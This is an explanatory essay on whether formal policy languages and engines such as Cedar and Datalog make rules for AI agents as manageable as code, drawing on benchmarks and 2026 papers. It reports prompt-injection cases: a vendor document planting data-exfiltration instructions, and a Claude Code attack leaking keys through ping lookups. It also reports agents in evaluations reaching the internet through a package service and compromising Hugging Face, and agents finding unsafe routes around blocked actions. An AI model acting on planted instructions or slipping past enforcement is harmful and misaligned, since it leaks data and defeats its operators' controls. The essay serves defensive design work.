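# Whether writing policies for autonomous agents can be made as manageable as writing software

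## What a policy for an agent is, and what "manageable" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools. To move money or send an email, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund $350 on order 8841", which other software carries out. Companies now use agents for refunds, bookings and customer records, and they need the agents to follow company rules.

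A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that define which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. People write policies in a policy language, a small formal language made for the purpose. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each tool call against the policy before the call takes effect, and allows or blocks it. Operating systems have worked this way for decades, and security engineers have an older name for the engine, the reference monitor. The arrangement is newer for agents, but companies can already buy it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released such an engine to its customers in March 2026, promising in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that security and compliance teams can set rules without changing the agent's code.

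People disagree on whether policies for agents are easier to manage than ordinary software. Some say they are, because policy languages are small enough for people to read and for machines to analyse. Others say the hard part has always been working out what the company wants, and that a new notation doesn't make this easier.

### From tool call to decision

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds under one rule:

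> The agent may issue a refund only if the customer is verified, the order is at most 30 days old, and the amount is at most $200 or a manager has approved it.

A customer asks for $350 back on an order from twelve days ago. Then:

1. The model writes the tool call `issue_refund(order=8841, amount=350)`.
2. The software around the model passes the call to the policy engine instead of the payment system.
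3. The engine gathers the facts on which the rule depends, such as the purchase date.
4. The engine evaluates the rule and returns "allow" or "block".
5. On "allow", the payment goes out. On "block", the agent receives a refusal, usually with a reason, and can try something else.

In this case the engine blocks the call because the amount is over $200 and no manager has approved it. Once an approval is on record, the same call goes through. If the order were 45 days old, the engine would block the call even with an approval.

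Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write this kind of check as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The answer depends only on what is inside the brackets. That excludes the model's reasoning and the customer's insistence, so the same call in the same state always gets the same answer. But correctly blocking a call doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. In one test task, the agent kept getting the same refusal, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five attempts.

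The refund rule contains four predicates, which are named yes-or-no conditions. The engine decides each of them from facts:

| Predicate | Fact behind it | Where the engine gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is verified | Login status | Session record |
| The order is at most 30 days old | Purchase date and today's date | Order database and clock |
| The amount is at most $200 | Amount | The tool call itself |
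| A manager has approved | Approval record | Approval system |

The model supplies the amount, which is harmless because the shop would pay the amount in the call. But if the model also supplied the purchase date, an agent that misremembered the date, or believed a customer who lied about it, could issue a refund after the 30-day limit. For this reason Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built an engine that accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. Commercial examples are less strict. One sample rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it reads the order date from the inputs of the tool call. AWS says those inputs come from the model, so the rule is reliable only if something else checks the date.

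Under default deny, the engine refuses any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how this works in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. The engine allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Some systems instead allow calls by default. The checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote let a call through unless one of them blocks it, and the call also goes through if a check crashes. This spares legitimate customers some pointless refusals, but a forgotten rule or a bug can let through a call that should have been refused.

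None of this helps if the agent can reach the money by another route. Every relevant action must pass through the policy engine before it takes effect, a condition called complete mediation. If the shop's agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, or one that runs arbitrary commands on the database, even a perfect refund rule won't restrict those tools. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces a real break-in partly to a lack of complete mediation. OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations, had no direct access to the internet, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. Through that service they reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

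### One rule, three notations

The English sentence above is the first form of the refund rule. A programmer could put the same conditions into the shop's application code, inside the function that pays out (amounts are in cents):

```python
def issue_refund(order, amount_cents, session):
    age_days = (date.today() - order.purchased_on).days
    if not session.customer_verified:
        return refuse("customer not verified")
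    if age_days > 30:
        return refuse("order older than 30 days")
    if amount_cents > 20000 and not order.manager_approved:
        return refuse("needs a manager's approval")
    return payments.refund(order.id, amount_cents)
```

As a formal policy, in Cedar's notation, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.customerVerified &&
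  context.orderAgeDays <= 30 &&
  (context.amountCents <= 20000 || context.managerApproved)
};
```

The signs `&&` and `||` mean "and" and "or". The policy follows the English almost clause by clause, while the code negates each condition and lists the reasons to refuse. This difference is partly a matter of style, since a programmer could write the positive condition in Python too. If the author leaves the whole rule out of the policy, the agent can refund nothing, whereas leaving the checks out of the code lets it refund everything. But if the author leaves out only the 30-day condition, both versions allow refunds on old orders.

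The policy is also shorter for a reason unrelated to its language, which is that it doesn't calculate the order's age or make a payment. Somebody still has to write the ordinary code that calculates `orderAgeDays` and passes it to the engine, and a fair comparison counts that code as part of the policy.

Both formal versions resolve an ambiguity in the English. A manager could read the sentence to mean that approval overrides every other condition, but the brackets in the policy rule out that reading. A specification gap is a difference between what a formal policy specifies and what its writers meant, and small details can create one. AWS's guide to Cedar states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but implements it with `amount < 500`, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

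### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The easier method is to put the rules into the agent's prompt, the text the model receives along with its task, and rely on the model to follow them. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from two benchmarks.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 279 customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. The agent has a written company policy to follow and tools that change a database, and a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark scores the outcome, for instance whether the database ends up in the right state.

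*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. It hides an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, a technique known as prompt injection. The benchmark measures utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate, which is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

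Both benchmarks have changed since publication, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in all three sets of tasks when it released *𝜏³-Bench*. AgentDojo began with 629 task-and-attack pairs, and the version in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949.

Putting the policy in an agent's prompt greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote requests meant to lure an agent into breaking a rule with a tool it was allowed to use. Without the policy in its prompt, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the figure fell to 14.8% on one test set and 13.2% on the other, but the agent also refused about 9% of harmless requests. Because the requests in the violation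 tests were designed to make the agent break rules, these violation rates don't show how often it would do so in everyday use.

A weaker model can do much worse even without an attacker. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, using a model with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Of the agent's calls that changed records, 66.3% broke the airline's policy. The share was 36.8% under a more lenient reading of one clause about asking the customer for confirmation. This gap suggests that these measurements depend heavily on how someone interprets the policy's wording.

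Such failures are hard to notice. Many of the airline tools in τ²-bench accept any well-formed request, so a forbidden cancellation succeeds. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of the failed runs of an inexpensive model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

Some teams use a second language model to check the first. Shang and colleagues trained one for the job, and it still let a forbidden call through in about 8% of the baited episodes. Such a guard is convenient because it can work from a policy in plain English, but its decisions are predictions, and nobody can tell from its rules what it will do next. A policy engine in the strict sense evaluates explicit rules and returns the same answer every time.

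Like the prompt, though, the engine needs the facts to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which adding an organisation's general rules to the prompt, without the particulars needed to apply them, reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to only 40.7%. Without those particulars, an engine given the same rules would also have to guess, or refuse.

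A policy can make an agent less useful by blocking legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a strict list of approved payees. Both of the 2026 models tested already resisted the benchmark's standard attack unaided, so the list had no successful attacks to prevent. It lowered utility from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The sample was only 20 task-and-attack pairs per condition. Still, a policy that blocks everything is perfectly secure but useless, so security should be measured together with utility.

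A rule binds an agent when it is enforced outside the model, so the failures of prompting don't show that agents need policy languages. The Python function above binds the agent as firmly as the Cedar rule does, provided the agent has no other way to pay. Reddy and colleagues wrote their own checks in Python. They also tried some on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests, and the checks didn't improve results. Successes went from 40 of 64 runs to 37, a difference within the noise. Whether to write a rule in a policy language or in ordinary code is a separate decision, which depends on manageability.

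### Four measures

"Manageable" covers at least four things: the effort and error rate of writing a policy, what tests can show about it, what can be proved about it, and how hard it is to change. Policies could do well on one and badly on another. They should be compared on each with ordinary code that enforces the same rule, because comparing a ten-line policy with an entire payment system would make the policy look more manageable than it is.

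Writing policies or software takes working hours and produces mistakes. Programmers catch some of these mistakes with type checkers, which can reject a comparison between a date and a sum of money before the program runs, and with code review, in which a colleague reads the change. For rules about permission, a count of mistakes has to separate wrongful refusals, which annoy customers, from wrongful approvals, which lose money. An average across checks can also hide large differences between them. When Reddy and colleagues audited their airline checks, the cancellation check had blocked 161 calls, all of them rightly, while the baggage check had blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. The same team had written both checks from the same policy document.

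Software has unit tests, which run one small piece of a program on chosen inputs, and regression suites, which rerun all the old tests after every change. These show only that the program works on the inputs someone thought to try. A test of a policy is a sample request with its facts and the expected decision. The refund rule has four yes-or-no predicates, which give 16 combinations. It should allow only the three in which a verified customer has a recent order and the amount is small, the refund is approved, or both. Testing all sixteen is easy, but twenty independent predicates would give 1,048,576 combinations. Even testing every combination would not check whether the limit falls at $200 or just below it, or whether the order's age was correct.

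A proof covers every possible request at once. It could show the shop that no refund above $200 ever goes out without a manager's approval, whatever the agent does. Ordinary software is seldom proved correct, though. A few operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries have machine-checked proofs, but nearly everything else, including software that banks run on, relies on tests and review. A policy can therefore be as manageable as software even if part of it can't be proved. The comparison should consider how much more a team can prove about a policy than about equivalent code, for the same effort. AWS says languages like Python are too difficult to analyse, but this is a vendor's claim and rather too sweeping. Yu and colleagues describe a system, VeriGuard, that does verify Python policy functions, though it needs a formal contract for each policy.

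The shop then raises the limit to $250, excludes gift cards, and gives the agent a new tool for store credit. Version control records who edited which line and lets the team undo it, and the regression suite catches some of the resulting errors. But the owner wants to know which customers will now get a different answer, and a list of edited lines does not show that. AWS argues that checks scattered through many tools and services become hard to audit, and that keeping the rules in one place avoids this. The argument is plausible, though AWS offers no measurements to support it. A central policy that denies by default also adds work, because the agent cannot use the store-credit tool until somebody writes a rule for it.

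## The case that policies are easier than code

People who expect policies to be easier to manage than code argue that a policy doesn't describe how to do the task, is kept separate from the application, and is written in a language too limited to express many common programming mistakes. They don't usually claim that a company's rules are simple.

### Leaving out how to do the task

To handle a refund, an agent has to understand the complaint, find the right order and reply to the customer. The refund rule covers none of these steps. It stays the same when the shop changes its model or rewrites its prompt, and it applies no matter what in the conversation led the agent to call `issue_refund`.

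Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, rely on this. Their tool, FORGE, treats the model as a black box and checks its actions against rules in Datalog, a language that came out of database research. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an attacker. Nobody has to predict whether the model will obey it, because one rule covers the case:

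```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action `a` that sends something outside the company, if untrusted input may have influenced the action and sensitive data may have gone into it.

It is this short because it relies on predicates defined elsewhere. `Tainted` and `HasSecret` each need two more rules, which trace influence from one event to the next, and FORGE has to record which messages and files fed into every step. Such definitions can take up more room than the rules, judging by the limits on AWS's service. It accepts up to 200 KB of policies per resource but up to 400 KB for the schema, the file that describes the available tools and their inputs. These are maximums, not typical sizes.

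Policies also grow with the business. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench each have hundreds of lines of constraints in English. A formal version would be far longer than the refund rule, though still much shorter than an airline's booking software. But a Python function that checks tool calls leaves out as much of the task as a formal policy does. The small size of policies is therefore a good reason to put a separate check in front of the agent, but only a weak reason to write it in a policy language instead of Python.

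### Rules in one place

Cedar's designers, most of them at AWS, argue for separating rules from application code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, use an invented to-do-list application called TinyTodo. Its function `get_list` shows a list to people who have a right to see it. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```python
def get_list(user, todo):
    if not user.is_admin:
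        if todo.owner != user:
            if user not in todo.readers:
                if user not in todo.editors:
                    return "access denied"
    return todo.contents()
```

The function rejects anyone who is not an administrator, the owner, a reader or an editor. If a programmer forgets the first `not`, ordinary users skip the nested checks and can read every list, while administrators become the only people the function can reject. Cutler and colleagues link mistakes like this to four of the 25 entries on a 2023 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. They also complain that an auditor has to read the whole application to find out whether editors can do everything that readers can, and that when the company introduces a new kind of user, programmers have to change several functions and may miss one.

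In the Cedar version, `get_list` makes a single call to the policy engine, and this call stays the same when the rules change. The rules themselves are in a separate file:

```
// Owners may do anything with their lists.
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource is List && resource.owner == principal };

// Administrators may do anything.
permit (
  principal in Team::"admin",
  action,
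  resource in Application::"TinyTodo"
);

// Readers and editors may view a list.
permit (principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when {
  principal in resource.readers ||
  principal in resource.editors
};

// Interns may not create lists.
forbid (
  principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to act on. Another policy, not shown here, lets every user create lists.

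For `get_list` alone, the three permits take up more space than the five lines of nested checks they replace. The policies save code in the rest of the application, because those for owners and administrators already cover TinyTodo's operations for updating, sharing and deleting lists and for managing the tasks on them.

Much of this is possible without a new language. A careful programmer would join the four conditions with "or", move them into a shared function, and keep all such functions in one file for the auditor to read. Keeping them there takes discipline, but so does using a policy language. Cedar's security guide reminds developers to put all their authorisation logic into policies and not spread it around the application.

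Complete mediation also takes discipline, because programmers have to call the engine in every function. It's easier for agents than for TinyTodo, because agents already act through tool calls, which can all go through one gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an engine that lets a team set a boundary once for all its agents and find every decision in one log. This is convenient, but a mistaken rule also affects all the agents at once.

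Keeping policies as separate text creates a risk of its own. If an application builds Cedar policies by pasting in user input, an attacker could supply input that ends the policy early and turns the rest into a comment, leaving a policy that permits anyone to do anything. Cedar's security guide demonstrates this attack, which works like SQL injection. Cedar addresses it with policy templates, which have marked slots that accept only a value.

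### What a weak language rules out

Unlike a Python function, a Cedar policy that checks refunds can't change the order, contact a server or run forever, because Cedar has no commands for these things.

The engine evaluates each permit and forbid separately, then combines the results by the rule described earlier. For a request *r*:

allow(*r*) ⇔ (some permit matches *r*) and (no forbid matches *r*)

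Suppose Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list in TinyTodo. The general policy permits this but the intern policy forbids it, so the engine denies the request. It would still deny the request if Aaron joined the administrators, because one forbid overrides any number of permits. A company can therefore write a prohibition without checking what its other rules permit.

Exceptions become harder, though. If one intern should be able to create lists, a new permit for her has no effect. Somebody has to edit the prohibition, for instance by adding an `unless` clause. AWS warns that such a clause only lifts the prohibition and doesn't grant permission, so the intern still needs a permit.

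The order of the policies doesn't appear in the formula, so rearranging them in Cedar doesn't change any decisions, as it can in a system where the first matching rule decides. Cedar policies also have no side effects, so one policy can't change data that another reads. The language has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. Most operations take constant time, and those that go through a collection take time proportional to its size.

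This removes several kinds of bug, but a policy can still grant too much access. If the policy for readers and editors lacks its `when` clause, every user can view every list. The missing `not` in `get_list` had much the same effect.

Cutler and colleagues also put unusual effort into the engine. They modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs, and proved, among other things, that Cedar always refuses a request that matches a forbid rule. Writing the proofs exposed several bugs. The team then compared the production engine with the model on large numbers of random inputs and found nearly two dozen more. Few companies would go to this trouble for their own permission checks, and with a shared language they don't have to. This may be a better argument for Cedar than how its rules look.

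### Checking a policy against a schema

When a Cedar policy fails with an error, the engine ignores that policy and decides from the others. This is safe for a permit policy. If the shop's software omits `orderAgeDays`, the refund rule fails, no other policy permits the refund, and the engine denies it.

The same mistake has the opposite effect in a forbid. Suppose the shop had permitted all refunds and then forbidden those on orders older than 30 days. If the order's age is missing, the engine can't evaluate the prohibition, so it ignores it and the refund goes out. An author who anticipates this can prevent it by forbidding refunds unless the age is present and at most 30 days.

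Cedar's validator is designed to catch such errors before anyone uses the policy. It needs a schema, which lists the application's kinds of users and objects, their attributes, and the actions each kind can take part in. TinyTodo's schema, for example, specifies that `GetList` involves a user and a list, and that every list has an owner, readers and editors.

Cedar's validator rejects misspelled attributes and actions, comparisons between text and numbers, and any use of an optional attribute without a check that it is present. It also warns about conditions that can never be true. An example in Cedar's validation guide misspells `numberOfLaptops` as `numberOfLatpops`. The policy's syntax is valid, so without a schema nothing would flag the mistake until the policy failed in use.

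Cedar's validator avoids false alarms by checking each policy separately for every action in the schema. For example, the policy for readers and editors refers to `resource.readers`. When someone creates a list, the resource is the whole application, which has no `readers` attribute, so a cruder tool would report an error. Cedar's validator detects that this policy applies only to `GetList`, so it never checks `resource.readers` against the application.

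Cedar's designers proved a theorem they call validation soundness. The published proof has four premises: the schema is well formed, the policies pass validation, the request matches the schema, and the data about users and objects matches it too. If all four hold, each policy evaluates to true or false, apart from a few kinds of error. With the default settings, the possible errors are numbers too large for 64 bits and references to objects that don't exist.

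Whether the premises about requests and data hold depends on the application. The guide to validation gives the example of an employee record with a field called `firstName` where the schema requires `name`. A policy that passed validation then fails on this record, and the engine ignores the policy. Cedar also includes tools for checking requests and data, but developers have to use them. In Amazon Verified Permissions, a hosted service for Cedar policies, AWS lets customers switch policy validation off.

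The validator can't detect a specification gap, such as a limit of $500 where the author meant $50. A strictly typed programming language would also catch many of the misspellings and mismatches that the validator catches, so the validator gives Cedar a bigger advantage over loosely typed code like `get_list` than over code in general.

### The price of the restrictions

Cutler and colleagues list four goals for a policy language. It should be expressive enough for the rules that applications need, fast, safe against policy writers' mistakes, and open to precise analysis. They argue that expressiveness conflicts with the other three, because a powerful language may contain constructs that run slowly, fail in unexpected ways, or prevent analysis.

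Cedar gives up some expressiveness. Its string matching is basic, and a policy can search only by testing whether something belongs to a set or a group. In the version Cutler and colleagues describe, policies can multiply whole numbers only by a constant, so a rule that depends on price times quantity would need the application to do the multiplication. Restrictions like this keep the policy simple partly by moving work back into ordinary code, where mistakes are as easy to make as before.

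Still, a more powerful language can be less convenient. Rego, a widely used policy language based on Datalog, can express more than Cedar but has no built-in idea of "allow" or "deny", so authors invent their own conventions, which later readers have to learn. Cedar also lets authors use the word `in` to follow membership through nested teams. Rego has no built-in way to do this, so authors have to write a graph search or make the application work out all the memberships in advance.

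In its designers' own tests on three example applications, Cedar was between 43 and 81 times faster than Rego, and about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships. The tests kept all data in memory, and OpenFGA's developers had not optimised their in-memory store. The difference hardly matters for agents. Palumbo and colleagues used a Datalog engine in customer-service tests and measured a median decision time below one millisecond, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

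The evidence on readability is much thinner. Cutler and colleagues report that Cedar's policies are "subjectively" as readable as those of Rego and OpenFGA, or more so. Their experiments covered expressiveness, speed and analysis but did not measure how well people read or write policies, which is a serious omission for a claim about manageability.

Other designers choose different restrictions. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog because it has recursion, which they need to trace influence through a long chain of messages and files. They limit how policies can use negation, so that a policy always reaches exactly one result on a finite set of facts. But no procedure can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent, and they accept that some analyses of recursive policies will be incomplete. Their version also lets rules call outside functions, including machine-learning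 classifiers, and a rule that calls a classifier is only as predictable as that classifier.

AWS has also moved towards more expressive policies. An ordinary Cedar policy evaluates one request at a time, so AWS offers an additional notation for rules that depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can permit a transfer only if the agent has looked up the destination account's balance within the past hour.

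### Explaining, analysing and tightening

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims that explicit policies are interpretable and analysable, and that people can tighten them without allowing anything previously excluded.

Policies are interpretable if people can explain each decision by pointing to stated rules. Cedar's engine supports this by returning the names of the policies that decided a request, along with any that failed to evaluate. This works well when a permit or forbid policy matches. When none does, the engine refuses by default and has no deciding policy to name, so a developer has to work out which permit should have matched and why it didn't. The explanation also doesn't establish whether the engine's inputs were correct. It can show that the engine treated a customer as verified, but not whether the login system was right.

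A policy is analysable if people can check it against a specification, which goes further than testing it against known attacks. How much they can check depends on the policy language. Cedar's designers kept the language small enough to translate every policy into logic that a solver can decide. Somebody still has to write the specification, and may make the same mistake in it as in the policy.

Tightening a policy cannot allow an action that the policy previously excluded. If *A* is the set of actions allowed before an edit and *A′* is the set allowed afterwards, tightening means that *A′* ⊆ *A*, so every action outside *A* is also outside *A′*. Adding a sentence to a prompt carries no such guarantee, because the new sentence can change how the model treats the old ones.

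The paper adds the condition that the policy's meaning stays fixed and its enforcement stays correct and unchanged. This condition can fail even when nobody edits a rule. If a programmer starts counting an order's age from delivery instead of purchase, the shop will pay refunds it would have refused the day before. If a schema change makes a forbid rule fail with an error, the engine ignores the prohibition. In an example from Cedar's security guide, Alice leaves a company and a new employee takes the username "alice". Any old policy that names Alice then gives the new employee her permissions.

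It must also be clear which edits tighten a policy. This is easy in Cedar because policies never refer to each other, so adding a forbid or deleting a permit can only shrink the set of allowed actions. Datalog rules can build on one another, which makes their effects harder to see. For example, one of Palumbo and colleagues' rules blocks a protected call when no approval is on record. If somebody adds a rule that counts a team leader's consent as approval, more calls go through, even though the new rule contains neither "allow" nor "deny". The guarantee also doesn't apply to edits that loosen a policy, and many everyday changes do, such as the shop raising its refund limit from $200 to $250.

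All three advantages require a well-defined list of actions. AWS generates the schema for its agent service from the tool descriptions and doesn't let policy authors add their own types. This suits a tool like `issue_refund`, whose inputs have a plain meaning. A tool that runs any command on a computer also counts as a single action, but its input could mean almost anything, so a rule about it has to interpret that text.

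The rules also need reliable facts. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces a policy holds only under complete mediation and when the facts match what happened. Datalog treats anything that isn't on record as false. If the record of an approval is missing, FORGE blocks the protected call, and somebody will probably complain. But if nobody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted, the rule against leaks won't stop the email.

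## The case that policies only move the difficulty

Sceptics accept that policy languages are small and that policy engines apply rules reliably, but they object that neither helps a company decide what its rules should be. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library for Python, made a similar complaint about proposals to prove AI systems safe: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Such a proof relies on a model of the world, and somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. A policy for an agent likewise relies on somebody having written the right rules.

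### A wrong rule, correctly enforced

The airline policy in τ²-bench lets the agent offer a certificate as compensation if an eligible customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking. Suppose the airline meant to compensate every eligible customer whose flight was late. A policy engine enforcing the written rule would always deny compensation to anyone who complains but keeps the booking, and its log would show no error.

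Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, use this example and define the specification gap as a set:

Gap = { (*s*, *a*) : written(*s*, *a*) ≠ required(*s*, *a*) }

Here *s* is the state of the system, including its records and the conversation so far, and *a* is a tool call. Both functions return "permit" or "deny". The first reflects the rules as written, and the second reflects what the company actually needs. A gap exists if they differ on even one pair of *s* and *a*. Choi and colleagues write that existing enforcement tools assume there is no gap and so "faithfully enforce the flawed specification".

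They looked for gaps in benchmark tasks that four leading models kept failing, and found three kinds. The first is a rule that links two things that should be independent, as the delay rule does. The second is a rule that lacks an exception. A shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer with a broken chair can't get an identical replacement. The third is a list of examples that the agent treats as complete. The airline's insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the benchmark expects the agent to accept other reasons too.

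These cases come from contradictions between the benchmark's policy documents and its expected answers, so they don't show how often real policies have gaps. Choi and colleagues chose to treat the answers as what the company wanted, though they acknowledge that benchmark maintainers would normally correct the answers instead. A real airline might well have meant its insurance clause literally. But this uncertainty helps the sceptics, because nothing in the policy or the expected answers shows which is wrong, and somebody would have to ask the airline.

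Proofs have the same limitation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass verification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Experts miss such omissions too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that expert reviewers labelled a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common "strong", although an empty list always satisfied it.

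For the shop, the equivalent would be a proof that no single refund above $200 goes out without a manager's approval. A policy that refuses all refunds passes this test. The current refund rule also passes, although an agent that can't refund $350 could make two refunds of $175 on the same order. The shop presumably meant to limit the total.

### What it would take for the English and the policy to agree

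*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues in favour of explicit policies, but it also gives a precise account of why they are hard to get right. It proposes that an English source *N* and a formal policy *P* should agree on every decision the system could face, a criterion it calls mutual entailment:

for every reachable state *s* and action *a*: *N*(*s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*, *a*)

Running the policy engine gives the right-hand side of the criterion, but finding the left-hand side requires interpreting the English rule. For a 45-day-old order with a manager's approval, the refund rule could mean either "block" or "allow". People can settle one such case by discussing it, but they can't discuss every reachable state. A program could go through many more states, but it would sometimes misinterpret the English. Nobody can therefore check the criterion directly, and *Agent Security is a Systems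 Problem* divides the remaining difficulty into three open problems.

The first is grounding, which means fixing the available actions and the meaning of every predicate. Until somebody has done this, the English and the policy can't be compared. In the refund rule, "verified" could mean that the customer has logged in, or that they have also confirmed a code sent by text message, and the English doesn't specify which. In a policy for an agent that browses the web, somebody would also have to decide which sites count as trusted.

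Policies remain hard to check even when all the meanings are fixed, because someone still has to judge whether an English sentence and a formula mean the same thing. Restricting both, for example by limiting the English to standard sentence patterns and the formulas to a small subset of the policy language, might make that judgement reliable enough, but this is an open question.

Results from Amster and colleagues suggest how reliable it is without such restrictions. In their tool, one language model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in whatever formula comes next. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. On specifications for short programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the tool caught 94.5% of the faulty ones and accepted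 91.7% of the correct ones. On mathematical statements in another language, Lean, it caught 88.4% of the faulty ones. A single model that compared the requirement and the formula directly, guided by a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches, caught 95.9% but wrongly rejected more of the correct statements. Averaged over faulty and correct statements, the two-step tool did better, and it would be useful to a human reviewer. But textbook programs and competition problems are tidier than company rules, and an engine would enforce any mistake the check missed.

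The third problem is synthesis, or producing the policy from the English. A trustworthy translator would have a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the English, and would update the policy when the English changes. Current systems typically have a language model translate the English and don't validate the result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

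Solving all three problems would not close the gap that Choi and colleagues describe. Mutual entailment tests whether the policy matches the English, but the English can be wrong. A perfect translation of the airline's delay rule would still refuse compensation to the same customers.

### Intent has to be stated for code too

The obvious reply is that programmers face the same difficulty. Lahiri says there has always been a gap between what people mean and what programs do, and gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurred twice. A programmer has to choose between them in any language. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the general point that if a requirement is informal and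 a program is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal.

This reply succeeds against anyone who says that the specification gap makes policies worse than code. The Python refund function would also allow two payments of $175. But it doesn't show that policies are easier, and it may limit how much easier they can be. Suppose that working out what the company wants takes a share *s* of the total effort, and that a policy language reduces the remaining effort by a fraction *r*. Then

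total saving = (1 − *s*) × *r*

If, to use invented numbers, *s* is 80% and *r* is one half, the company saves only 10%. The two sides can therefore agree about the merits of Cedar and still disagree about whether it makes policies manageable.

Optimists can answer that formal rules also reduce *s*, because writing them exposes questions nobody had asked. There is some evidence for this from programming. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs for which they give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. For example, if the user asks for the elements shared by two lists that each contain the number 2 twice, TiCoder asks whether the answer should include one 2 or both. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A shop manager could answer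 similar questions about refunds. But the study was small and used short programming exercises, so its results may not carry over to a company's rules, where the people answering may disagree with one another.

A second reply is that a policy can be useful without capturing everything the company wants. The shop may be unsure how to treat a late return from a loyal customer, but certain that it never wants to refund more than the customer paid. A policy that rules out every outcome the shop is sure it doesn't want is valuable, even if it disagrees with the English rules elsewhere. Lahiri makes a similar case for partial specifications of code. In a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by a language model caught only one bug in eight, but these included some that an older tool had missed.

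This reply is logically sound, but whether it holds in practice depends on whether the policy excludes the bad outcome or only one route to it. Dantas and colleagues report a study on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That measure also counts a task as a failure if the agent does no harm but leaves the work undone, so it understates how much protection the blocking gave. Dantas and colleagues say the result, which comes from a single study, needs independent replication. It is still a good reason for the shop to limit the total paid out on an order through all the agent's tools, not just the amount of each call to `issue_refund`.

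### Conditions that no policy language defines

Older policies usually control a fixed list of actions. An operating system has a known set of system calls, the requests that programs make to it. Android app developers choose from permissions that the system's makers have defined, and most apps do a limited set of tasks. An agent, however, can combine tools in new ways while it works, visit any web address and take any number of steps. Its task comes from the user, so no developer can list in advance everything it will need.

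*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* illustrates the consequences with an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but let the agent freely run `ping`, which is normally used to check whether another computer is reachable. Before contacting a computer by name, `ping` looks up the name on the internet, and the lookup can carry information. An attacker hid instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and send them out through these lookups. Anthropic wanted to prevent data from leaking, but its approval rule applied to particular commands, and a command that looked harmless could leak data.

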